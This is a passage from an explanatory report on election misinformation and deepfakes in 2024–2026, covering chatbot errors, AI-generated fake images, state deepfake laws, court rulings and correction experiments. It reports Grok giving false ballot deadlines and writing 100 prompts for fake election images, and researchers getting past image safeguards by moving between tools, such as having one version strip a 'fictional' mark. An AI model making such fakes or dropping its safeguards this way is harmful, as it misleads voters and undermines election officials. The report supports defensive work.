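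Outsiders pressed the companies to do more. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to them in March 2026. In June, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), from a group of civil society organizations, asked them to prevent misuse and noted that redrawn districts had already left many voters confused about where to vote. By October, senior Democrats were warning of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). The companies also had reasons to keep quiet. Bernard recalls that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, gave nonpartisan funding for election administration in 2020 and that Trump later threatened him with prison.

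### Waiting for a note

X's Community Notes, which Meta has copied, lets volunteers write a correction under a post. Other users see the note only after enough volunteers rate it helpful, including some who have usually disagreed in their past ratings. This rule stops one side from flooding the other's posts with notes, but it also means that notes take longest to appear, or never do, when the two sides see the facts differently, as they usually do during a disputed count.

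Notes on X take a long time to appear compared with the life of a post. Several analyses put the typical wait at around half a day. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which studied notes up to early 2025, found an average of about two weeks, though slow notes on old posts raise the average. Most proposed notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts on X and found that 74 percent showed users no accurate note.

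An election clerk can't order a community note on a fake post, but she can make one easier to write by publishing a page that volunteers can link to. A dated county page that gives the polling hours is a better source than a news story, which may not exist yet.

### Grok and the ballot deadlines

The best-documented complaint from election officials to a technology company was about a chatbot's answers. President Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on X, which claimed that the deadline to change the ballot had already passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The deadline had not passed in any of them. If it had, Vice President Kamala Harris could not have replaced Biden on the ballot there.

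Only paying subscribers could use Grok then, but they posted screenshots of its answer, and the claim reached millions of people on X and other platforms. Election officials contacted X. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said the company responded with the equivalent of a shrug. Grok kept giving the false answer until 31 July, ten days after it first appeared.

On 5 August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk asking that Grok send people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, as ChatGPT already did. By then X had corrected the answer about the deadlines, but the secretaries wanted a more lasting fix. Later that month X began to show a link to Vote.gov, the federal voter information site, ahead of Grok's answers about elections. Clapman (2024) wrote about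 the episode for the Brennan Center in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*.

Five state officials, who together represent more than 30 million people, needed a month to get a link. Their complaint was especially strong because each of them administers the deadlines in question. A false answer that stayed up for ten days in July did little lasting harm. In November, a false answer about when voters can fix a rejected mail ballot could stay up just as long, and in many states that would be longer than the whole period for fixing one.

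### Old conspiracy theories and new ones

Two years later, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would endorse false claims about elections. Between February and August 2026, its researchers questioned Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. They posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, using the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and argued with the answers. No chatbot endorsed any of the theories. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to agree with users.

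The details were less reliable than the conclusions. One response in three contained a factual error, one in three had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Ahmed reports that no state requires this. Norden said many of the dead links pointed to federal pages that the administration had taken down. A clerk should therefore check a chatbot's rebuttal before borrowing from it.

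ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) had a similar result in September. No model affirmed misleading claims in more than 4 percent of cases, though Meta's Muse Spark hedged in 22 percent and Gemini in 18 percent.

The claims in these tests were mostly old, so the models could draw on many published rebuttals. A new fake has no rebuttals yet. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Norden expects the themes of election rumors to stay the same from year to year, which helps the chatbots. But when a rumor says that a particular county threw out a particular truckload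 of ballots, its details are new, and until the county posts an answer, a chatbot searching the web will find only the rumor. This is another reason for election officials to publish early, and in text that a search engine can read rather than as an image on Instagram.

### Making and spotting fake images

The same researchers then asked AI tools to produce evidence for the theories the chatbots had rejected. They first asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would generate convincing fakes. Most refused, but Grok wrote all 100 after noting that some of the images could cause unrest and that its list of forbidden activities did not include election disinformation. It did so again when the team repeated the request.

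Every tool produced at least some convincing fakes from those prompts. The fakes depicted a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that nobody had asked for.

Safeguards often failed when the researchers switched from one AI tool to another. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing that it was fictional, and would not remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. Runway, a video and image tool, made a scene of mail tampering but showed ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots.

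In October the team reran its image prompts on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real improvements. Based on Ahmed's account, that company appears to be OpenAI.

| Tool | Earlier tests, 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; fast version removed the "fictional" mark from a memo | Made cartoons instead; slower version refused the memo |
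| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company deliberately changed ChatGPT to turn requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, into cartoons. A cartoon of a shredded ballot can still make a joke or an argument, but people are unlikely to mistake it for a photograph. The rule is also simpler to apply than judging each user's motives.

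In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had found that four image tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of tests. The prompts and tools differ, so that figure can't measure how much worse the problem has become, but it shows that the companies had two years' warning.

Most chatbots also failed to recognize the fakes, even their own, and some described them as photographs of real events. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required large AI providers to put hidden provenance data in the images they generate and to offer a free detection tool. Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't checking for this data two months later. Gemini, the exception, read the data and, when it found none, advised the user to look for other evidence.

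One company's detection tool may not read another's labels, so a clerk with a suspicious image might have to try Google's detector, then OpenAI's, then Meta's. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested the tools of thirteen companies and judged, in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, that they need work. Someone who wants to hide an image's origin can also remove its labels. A positive result is still worth attaching to a report to a platform, because it settles whether the image is AI-generated, which the moderator may have to determine.

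### Wrong answers about how to vote

Chatbots can also misinform voters without anyone making a fake. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), Gardner and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good describe a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search features. A firm commissioned by the nonprofit collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions in 63 competitive races. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14 percent of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

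Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection has some merit because one of its safeguards is a banner that sends voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service, but the banner doesn't correct the wrong date underneath it. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

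Other tests give different estimates of the size of the problem. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting mostly accurate (92 to 95 percent), though answers to Spanish prompts were less accurate. ISD judged 29 percent of answers to neutral English questions incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. The difference probably reflects how strictly each team marked answers. An answer that omits a county's new drop box is incomplete but won't stop anyone from voting, while one that gives last year's registration deadline might.

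Pew Research Center found in October 2026 that only 8 percent of U.S. adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. In a county of 40,000 adults, that is 3,200 people. If each had asked one question about how to vote, the 14 percent error rate would mean about 450 wrong answers, and Greene's rates would mean between 160 and 260. The real number would be lower, since many people ask about candidates instead. A clerk can find the errors by putting her county's ten most common questions to the main chatbots every week during voting. If a wrong answer came from an old page on her own website, she should correct that page first.

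### The AI companies' election teams

OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center for the midterms to prevent its models from acting in a rogue way and users from breaking its terms, according to Molly Parks's *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (2026). WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that the center also aimed to support voters and that Anthropic made its own pledge to fight misinformation. Both companies get voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, which compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI also added live vote counts from the Associated Press. Google points users to official sources, but xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy when Bernard compared the companies in June.

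These teams can see things that no election office can. In October OpenAI announced that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. A county election office would have seen only the published articles and their bylines. On election night, in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026), Newton asked whether this revival of an old social media practice was working. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the companies choose which operations to announce and don't publish the ones they missed.

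An AI company may be able to say whether its tool made a reported item, close the account that made it and block similar requests, but it can't delete a video from Facebook, as the platform can. After the New Hampshire robocalls, ElevenLabs suspended the account of the person who had cloned Biden's voice, according to press reports within a week of the calls. The message had already gone out by then, but the suspension could have prevented a second one.

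Few election offices know whom to contact. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the meeting that Bode and Groome report a large communication gap between AI companies and election offices. The gap leaves officials without access to tools that could help them. There is no federal law on AI in elections, so nothing sets out what the companies and offices must do for each other.

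In 2026, OpenAI offered briefings through the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors, and gave state election authorities and voting machine manufacturers free access to cyber defense models. These offers serve the 50 state offices and a handful of companies. The gap in access is widest for the thousands of counties and townships, where most fakes about ballots and polling places are set. Local officials have to contact OpenAI through their state office or use the same form as the public. A state office could cheaply close part of this gap by keeping one list of working contacts at platforms and AI companies, testing it every September, and sending it to every clerk before the first ballots go out.

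## What laws and courts can do before the votes are counted

Courts and regulators can compel people to act when a platform refuses an election office's request to remove a fake, but seldom in time. In New Hampshire, the state took 16 days to name the company behind the calls that cloned Biden's voice, and the FCC's fine and the jury's verdict came many months after the primary. A clerk who finds a fake on the Sunday before an election needs an order by Tuesday or, in a close race, before the board certifies the result a few weeks later.

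### What the state laws cover

The number of states with laws on AI-generated election content rose from five in 2023 to 26 in early 2026, according to the R Street Institute. Maryland became the 30th in May, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Louisiana followed in June. Public Citizen campaigns for these laws, and its *Tracker* listed 33 states that had enacted one by 15 June. A judge has struck down Hawaii's law and Massachusetts let its own expire in February 2025, which leaves 31. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, gave about the same total in October, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures.

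Most of these laws only require a label. At least 28 states make advertisers disclose AI-generated content. In California, for example, political committees must add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. These rules work on campaigns, which sign their ads and want to stay out of trouble, but someone who clones a clerk's voice to send voters to the wrong polling place will not add a label.

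A few states have gone further and banned some fakes outright. The table compares three of those bans.

| State | What the law bans | When | Who can act | Status at the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 2839) | Realistic digital fakes likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in a result | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after | The government and anyone who received the fake | A judge ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025 |
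| Minnesota | Realistic fakes of a real person, made without consent, to injure a candidate or influence a result | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting starts | Prosecutors, the attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate | No court has ruled on whether it is constitutional |
| Texas | Deceptive videos of a real person, meant to injure a candidate or influence a result | Within 30 days of an election | Prosecutors | In force |

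Most states now offer early voting, so a ban that counts back from election day gives early voters fewer days of protection before they vote than people who vote on the day. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Dan Patrick, after his campaign ran AI-generated ads showing her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin argues that the state's 30-day ban should count back from the start of early voting, which would have started it on 19 September instead of 4 October.

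In a close race, the days after the vote matter as much as the days before it. Of the three laws, only California's clearly covered them. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes the extra 60 days of coverage, which applied to fakes of election officials, ballots and voting equipment. A forged recording of a clerk "admitting" to changed totals during the canvass would have been covered.

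Election officials otherwise get little attention in these laws because legislators wrote them mainly with candidates in mind. Minnesota's definition covers any individual, so a clerk whose voice someone cloned could ask a judge for an order herself. Texas's law covers only video, so it excludes robocalls. None of the three laws would have helped Bucks County much in 2024, because the fake video of a man tearing up ballots used a performer and imitated no particular person.

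### Why a judge rejected California's ban

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", had posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He sued California on 17 September 2024, minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Judge John Mendez blocked the law on 2 October, 15 days after the suit, which may be the fastest ruling in any of the recent deepfake cases.

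Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. The First Amendment allows some restrictions on speech, but a law that restricts speech because of its subject must pass strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

Mendez found that AB 2839 singled out speech about candidates, election officials, ballots and voting. The law also favored one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might "undermine confidence" in a result but allowed fakes that built confidence. California passed the first half of the test because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the Biden robocalls as an example.

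The law failed the second half of the test. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost, without showing that it had fooled or harmed anybody. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer, which in many videos would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague for speakers to know what it prohibited.

He suggested that California could have limited its ban to provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to speech that actually interferes with voters. The Supreme Court similarly noted in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". States therefore have the strongest legal case for banning false voting instructions, which are also the fakes that can most directly cause people to lose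 their votes. Such a ban wouldn't need to mention AI. The legal case for banning invented candidate statements, the subject of most of the new laws, is much weaker.

Mendez's reasoning about alternatives is less convincing. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, were "scalable solutions". In the 2024 campaign, though, about three-quarters of the misleading election posts in one sample on X showed users no accurate note, and Grok gave out false ballot deadlines for ten days. The state had to prove that such tools don't work, and a better-prepared state might do so, but AB 2839 would still have failed because it was too broad.

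### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's ban has survived because the courts haven't ruled on whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted his Harris video without a label. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) held that Kohls could not sue, since a video labeled as parody isn't a deepfake under the law. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for. The judges declined to give the two sides "guidance" on whether the law is constitutional. In March, Kohls and Franson asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, and no ruling against the law appears to have followed before the midterms.

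On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on deceptive election deepfakes in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satire site. The law had barred people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). That last phrase could have covered a fake notice about a polling place, but only if the notice was an advertisement. Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

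A Montana case shows how long enforcement can take even when the offender is known. In spring 2026 a political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed flyers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* dates one complaint to 20 April and the regulator's letter about it to 29 April. The letter came nine days after the complaint and only opened an investigation and set a deadline for a reply.

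The committee then sued on 6 May. On 16 September, 133 days later, Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee and Dan Bartel, who coordinates its ads. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order cleared the way for the ads they planned for the general election. Watters limited her order to those two because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, that judges generally can't block a policy for everyone. The law therefore still applied to every other committee in Montana for the last seven weeks of the campaign.

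### Why the platform is usually out of reach

A court order against the person who posted a fake doesn't help much if that person is anonymous or in Russia. The company hosting the fake is easy to find, but a 1996 federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects it. Under Section 230, an online service must not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. The law also rules out lawsuits and liability under conflicting state or local laws, according to the text quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

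In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an online service keeps its legal protection for users' posts even after someone tells it that a post is false. Even if a county sends Facebook proof that a video is fake, Facebook can leave it up without legal risk. Users remain responsible for what they post, as FindLaw explains in discussing Minnesota's ban.

California tried to get around this with a second law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates within 72 hours of a user's report. The deadline for a deepfake reported on the Sunday before an election could have fallen on Wednesday, after the polls had closed, so the law would have been too slow for the worst cases even if it had survived. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck it down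 on 5 August 2025 in a suit that X had joined. The decision rested on Section 230. According to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, he found that the law treated platforms as publishers and replaced their judgment about content with the state's. California appealed, and both sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled before the midterms.

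X fared worse in Minnesota. Judge Laura Provinzino threw out its claim that Section 230 overrides the state's deepfake ban (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). The judge did not decide X's First Amendment claim. The two outcomes are compatible because California's law imposed requirements on platforms, while Minnesota's punishes people who share deepfakes.

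Section 230 doesn't protect companies from federal criminal charges, and it covers only content that "another" party provides, so a company may be responsible for a false deadline that its own chatbot invents. Courts have barely tested that. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also held, in a case against Meta, that Section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued, so Meta could not appeal immediately when a lower court refused to apply it. EFF called the result absurd. The ruling will make some lawsuits longer and more expensive, but that won't help a clerk who has to respond to a rumor on a Sunday.

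No federal law sets a deadline for platforms to remove fakes about voting, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after the person depicted reports them.

### The quickest American orders

No American court or official appears to have forced the removal of a deepfake before the polls closed in 2024, 2025 or 2026. Patrick's campaign took down its Goodwin ads after her complaint, without being ordered to, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". Other candidates sent lawyers' letters, which are not legally binding. Rebecca Cooke sent one to Representative Derrick Van Orden on 30 September 2026, singling out a video he had posted in August. He answered with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist", Walker reports. A candidate in North Carolina sent a similar letter, although the state has no law on AI in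 campaign ads.

Judges can nevertheless act quickly. On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterms, one ordered the federal government to pull three taxpayer-funded ads from television and social media because they appeared to be political or propaganda, according to LAist's *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled from TV* (2026). Nobody had called the ads deepfakes, and the case was easier than most because the advertiser was the government, which can't hide from a court or claim a free-speech right to spend public money on a campaign.

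A 2020 robocall case is a better model for election offices. That August, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative activists, sent robocalls to about 85,000 people warning that voting by mail would expose them to the police and debt collectors. A civil rights group and several voters sued on 16 October under the Voting Rights Act and a Reconstruction-era law against intimidating voters. On 28 October, six days before the election, Judge Victor Marrero ordered the two men to call the same people with a correction by the next day.

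A court-ordered correction, as in the Wohl case, suits a phone call better than removal does, because there is nothing to take down and the caller has the list of everyone who heard the lie. The court could order one in that case because the recording named both men. In New Hampshire, the public did not learn Kramer's name until a month after the primary, so a judge would have had no one to order to send a correction before the vote. An office that traced a call to the company that placed it could try asking a judge to make that company send the correction, but the trace alone took about ten days in 2024.

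If a website or local group has a known owner, the county attorney can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can grant without hearing the other side if the harm is immediate. Some state courts also prepare for election day, as in Pennsylvania, where each county's trial court must stay in session while people vote. An election office can save hours by deciding beforehand which court to use, who will sign the sworn statement, and which records to attach.

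Criminal charges come too late to affect a count. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Douglass Mackey for posting images in 2016 that gave Clinton supporters false instructions to vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023. In July 2025, nearly nine years after the posts, an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

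### Removal orders in Buenos Aires and Brazil

Some other countries have election courts that can order a platform to remove a post within hours. On 17 May 2025, the night before Buenos Aires elected half its city legislature, accounts on X posted AI-generated videos of Mauricio Macri, the former president who leads the PRO party. In them, he appeared to announce that PRO had withdrawn its lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to ask people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. PRO complained, and that same night the city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the posts within two hours.

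Even that was late for a video posted on a Saturday evening. The video had also been copied to other accounts and private chats, which an order against particular posts does not reach. Adorni finished first the next day with about 30 percent, less than three points ahead of Leandro Santoro, and Lospennato came third with about 16 percent. The fake could in principle have affected who won by moving her voters to Adorni, but nobody has measured whether it moved any.

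Brazil gives its Superior Electoral Court wider powers. The court organizes national elections, counts the votes and judges the disputes, so the body that knows whether a claim about the count is true can also order its removal. Removal orders normally give platforms at least 24 hours to comply. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the court adopted a faster procedure for false claims about voting and counting. Platforms had two hours to comply, or one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. They were fined between 100,000 and 150,000 reais, then roughly $19,000 to $29,000, for each hour they were late. The court's president could also extend an order to identical copies without a new case, which addresses the kind of reposting that made the Bucks County denial ineffective.

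In February 2024 the court went further and banned deepfakes in campaigns, whether they help or hurt a candidate. A candidate who uses one can lose the right to run or, if already elected, lose the office. The ban came ahead of that year's municipal elections and more than two years before the general election of October 2026.

Companies have strong reasons to obey Brazilian courts, which can block their services nationwide. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after refusing to obey orders from Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes to block accounts. He had the whole site blocked from 30 August. X eventually complied, paid its fines and returned on 8 October, two days after the first round of the municipal elections. The orders came from criminal investigations, not from the electoral court, and did not concern AI, but the same threat backs any removal order. The block cut millions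 of voters off from a major source of campaign news, both true and false, for more than five weeks.

Critics call these powers censorship, and they have good examples. Augusto Aras, then Brazil's prosecutor general, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the 2022 procedure as prior censorship, and the court refused within days. That same week the electoral court ordered a media company, Brasil Paralelo, to delay its documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until the day after the runoff, although the film was not a deepfake. Justice Cármen Lúcia voted for the delay while warning that censorship must not return to Brazil.

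Defenders reply that a lie about the voting machines can't be undone after the vote either, and that Brazilian judges must give reasons for each order. This argument is strongest for a false voting date, which anyone can check, and weaker during a disputed count, when the body that runs the count would also decide which doubts about the count people may read. An American court would almost certainly strike down such a power, and in a race decided by a few hundred votes, the losing side would have reason to distrust any official who used it.

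## Whether corrections change what voters believe

When neither a platform nor a judge removes a fake in time, an election office can rely only on its own correction. Bucks County issued one within hours, but nobody measured how many people it persuaded. The best available evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read either a correction or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the correction.

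### Testing CISA's own text

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, two of which used articles adapted from CISA's rumor page. In one, 3,772 members of an American online panel each read five short articles in the weeks before the 2022 midterms. One group read prebunking articles, which warned of false rumors about the coming election and explained safeguards such as the protection of drop boxes and the certification of voting machines. Another group read about Republican judges, governors and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election. A placebo group read about hiking, sauces and other unrelated subjects.

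In February 2023 the researchers repeated the design with 2,949 Brazilians, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed the Congress building. The prebunking text came from the Superior Electoral Court, so this experiment most resembled an election office defending its own count. The other correction mostly quoted Bolsonaro's allies, including one of his sons, affirming that the election was legitimate.

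| Who answered, and what they believed | Placebo | Prebunking | Sources mostly from the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Republicans: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| All Brazilians: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Third of Brazilians warmest toward Bolsonaro: confident in the 2022 election | 20.0% | 28.2% | 28.5% |

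Both corrections helped most among the people most inclined to doubt the result. The gain of about four points among all Americans looks small partly because 61 percent gave the most confident answer about Biden's victory before reading anything, so they could not become more confident on this measure.

"Prebunking" is a slightly misleading word for these articles, because the researchers assumed that nearly everyone had already heard claims of fraud in 2020. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed explanation helps people who already know the general accusation, but it can't show whether reaching them early makes a difference.

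### New facts did more than warnings

Many offices tell voters to beware of misinformation. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested whether adding such a warning to explanations of election security helps, using 2,030 people from the American panel. Some participants read only the explanations, and others first read a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were trying to confuse voters. The explanations alone improved five of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud, while the explanations with the warning improved none. The two versions differed significantly on only one measure, so the warning probably added nothing, but there is little evidence that it did harm.

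Both versions reduced belief in false statements about elections, from 19.5 percent in the placebo group to 10.6 percent without the warning and 12.3 percent with it. Among Republicans, belief fell from 41.3 percent to 19.7 percent without the warning and 24.4 percent with it. The researchers suspect that the version with the warning was less effective among Republicans because it reminded them of fact-checkers, whom many of them consider partisan.

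In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the increase in trust to "novel facts about how elections are secured". If he is right, New Mexico offers counties a better model than a poster telling people to trust official sources. The state explains that the numbers on its results site before election day are test data, which few voters already know.

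Confidence was harder to change than knowledge. The share of Americans confident in the 2022 election was 86.8 percent in the placebo group and almost the same in the other two groups. Similarly, in an experiment after Arizona's 2022 race for governor, in which Maricopa County's printers produced faint ballots, researchers could debunk specific false claims about the race but did not change voters' broader beliefs about fraud. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), who summarize that experiment in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, wondered whether earlier corrections had been too brief.

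In the last four days before the 2024 election, 871 conservative Republicans worked through either about 24 lessons on election security and fraud claims or a similar course on the branches of government. Both courses had an AI tutor and rewarded people for learning the facts, but not for changing their minds. The election lessons debunked false claims from both parties. They raised belief in the integrity of U.S. elections by 9.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and by 14.7 points among people who had started out distrustful.

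No county can put its voters through 24 lessons, but the result is still good evidence that party loyalty does not stop people from accepting facts. The impracticality also matters less to a clerk because her aim is usually narrow. If a rumor says that staff left a drop box unlocked, she needs people to stop believing that, and short corrections are fairly good at changing specific beliefs.

### Prebunks that an AI model drafted

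A small office may not have anyone free to write explanations for every likely rumor. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI model could write them. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the text of CISA's rumor page and an article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that promoted one of five election rumors. The model then wrote a short article to prepare readers for that rumor.

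In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these prebunks or an article about remote work, and then read the Breitbart article. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumor rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the remote-work group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunked group. This effect of about half a point was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Confidence in the national vote count fell in both groups, but by about 0.2 points less in the prebunked group.

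The benefit varied with how persuasive the rumor was. An article about suspicious voter rolls raised belief by one point in the remote-work group and by only 0.05 points in the prebunked group. An article claiming that a late batch of 120,000 votes for Biden was impossible persuaded hardly anyone, so the prebunk had little to prevent. That leaves open how well prebunking works against rumors about late-counted ballots, which are especially likely in a close race. Linegar and colleagues cite a more directly relevant 2024 experiment by Lockhart and colleagues, which found that voters distrust delayed results and that a prebunking message protects against this distrust.

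Prebunks that the model wrote without human review worked about as well as those the researchers had reviewed. This is weak evidence that an office can skip the review, because the reviewed and unreviewed articles dealt with different rumors. An office is also responsible for everything it publishes, and a third of the chatbot answers in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests contained a factual error. Linegar and colleagues note that the CISA page they used is no longer available, so offices that want to copy the method will need their own source text.

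### Why a voice from the losing side helps

Republican sources raised Republicans' acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points, while the text from CISA's page raised it by 6. People expect politicians to defend their own side and discount what they say accordingly. A Republican who says that a Democrat won isn't defending his own side, so listeners have less reason to disbelieve him.

The advantage did not hold in Brazil, where prebunking reduced belief in fraud more than the allies' statements did. Carey and colleagues point out that a partisan source is useful only if readers know who he is and why the statement goes against his interests. He may lose standing with his own side by making it, and his later statements would then be less persuasive.

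Representative Mike Lawler's statement about the broken scanners in Westchester County fits the pattern, since he was the supposed victim of the plot he denied. But these experiments quoted nationally known figures about national elections, and none tested a local party chair speaking about a county's ballots. The researchers expect that a partisan source who also supplies new facts would be especially effective, though they did not test that combination. A clerk could easily ask the party chair to describe how staff seal and log the ballot bags, instead of only saying that he trusts the clerk.

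### A known fake can still shape judgment

Correcting a video is harder than correcting a written claim. Even people who accept that a video is fake may still believe what it showed. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read no warning. Some watched a genuine recording of an actor performing the same script, and a control group watched a version in which noise covered the confession. The table gives the share of participants in the second experiment (275 people) who judged Carter guilty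 because of what the video showed.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% | n/a | n/a |

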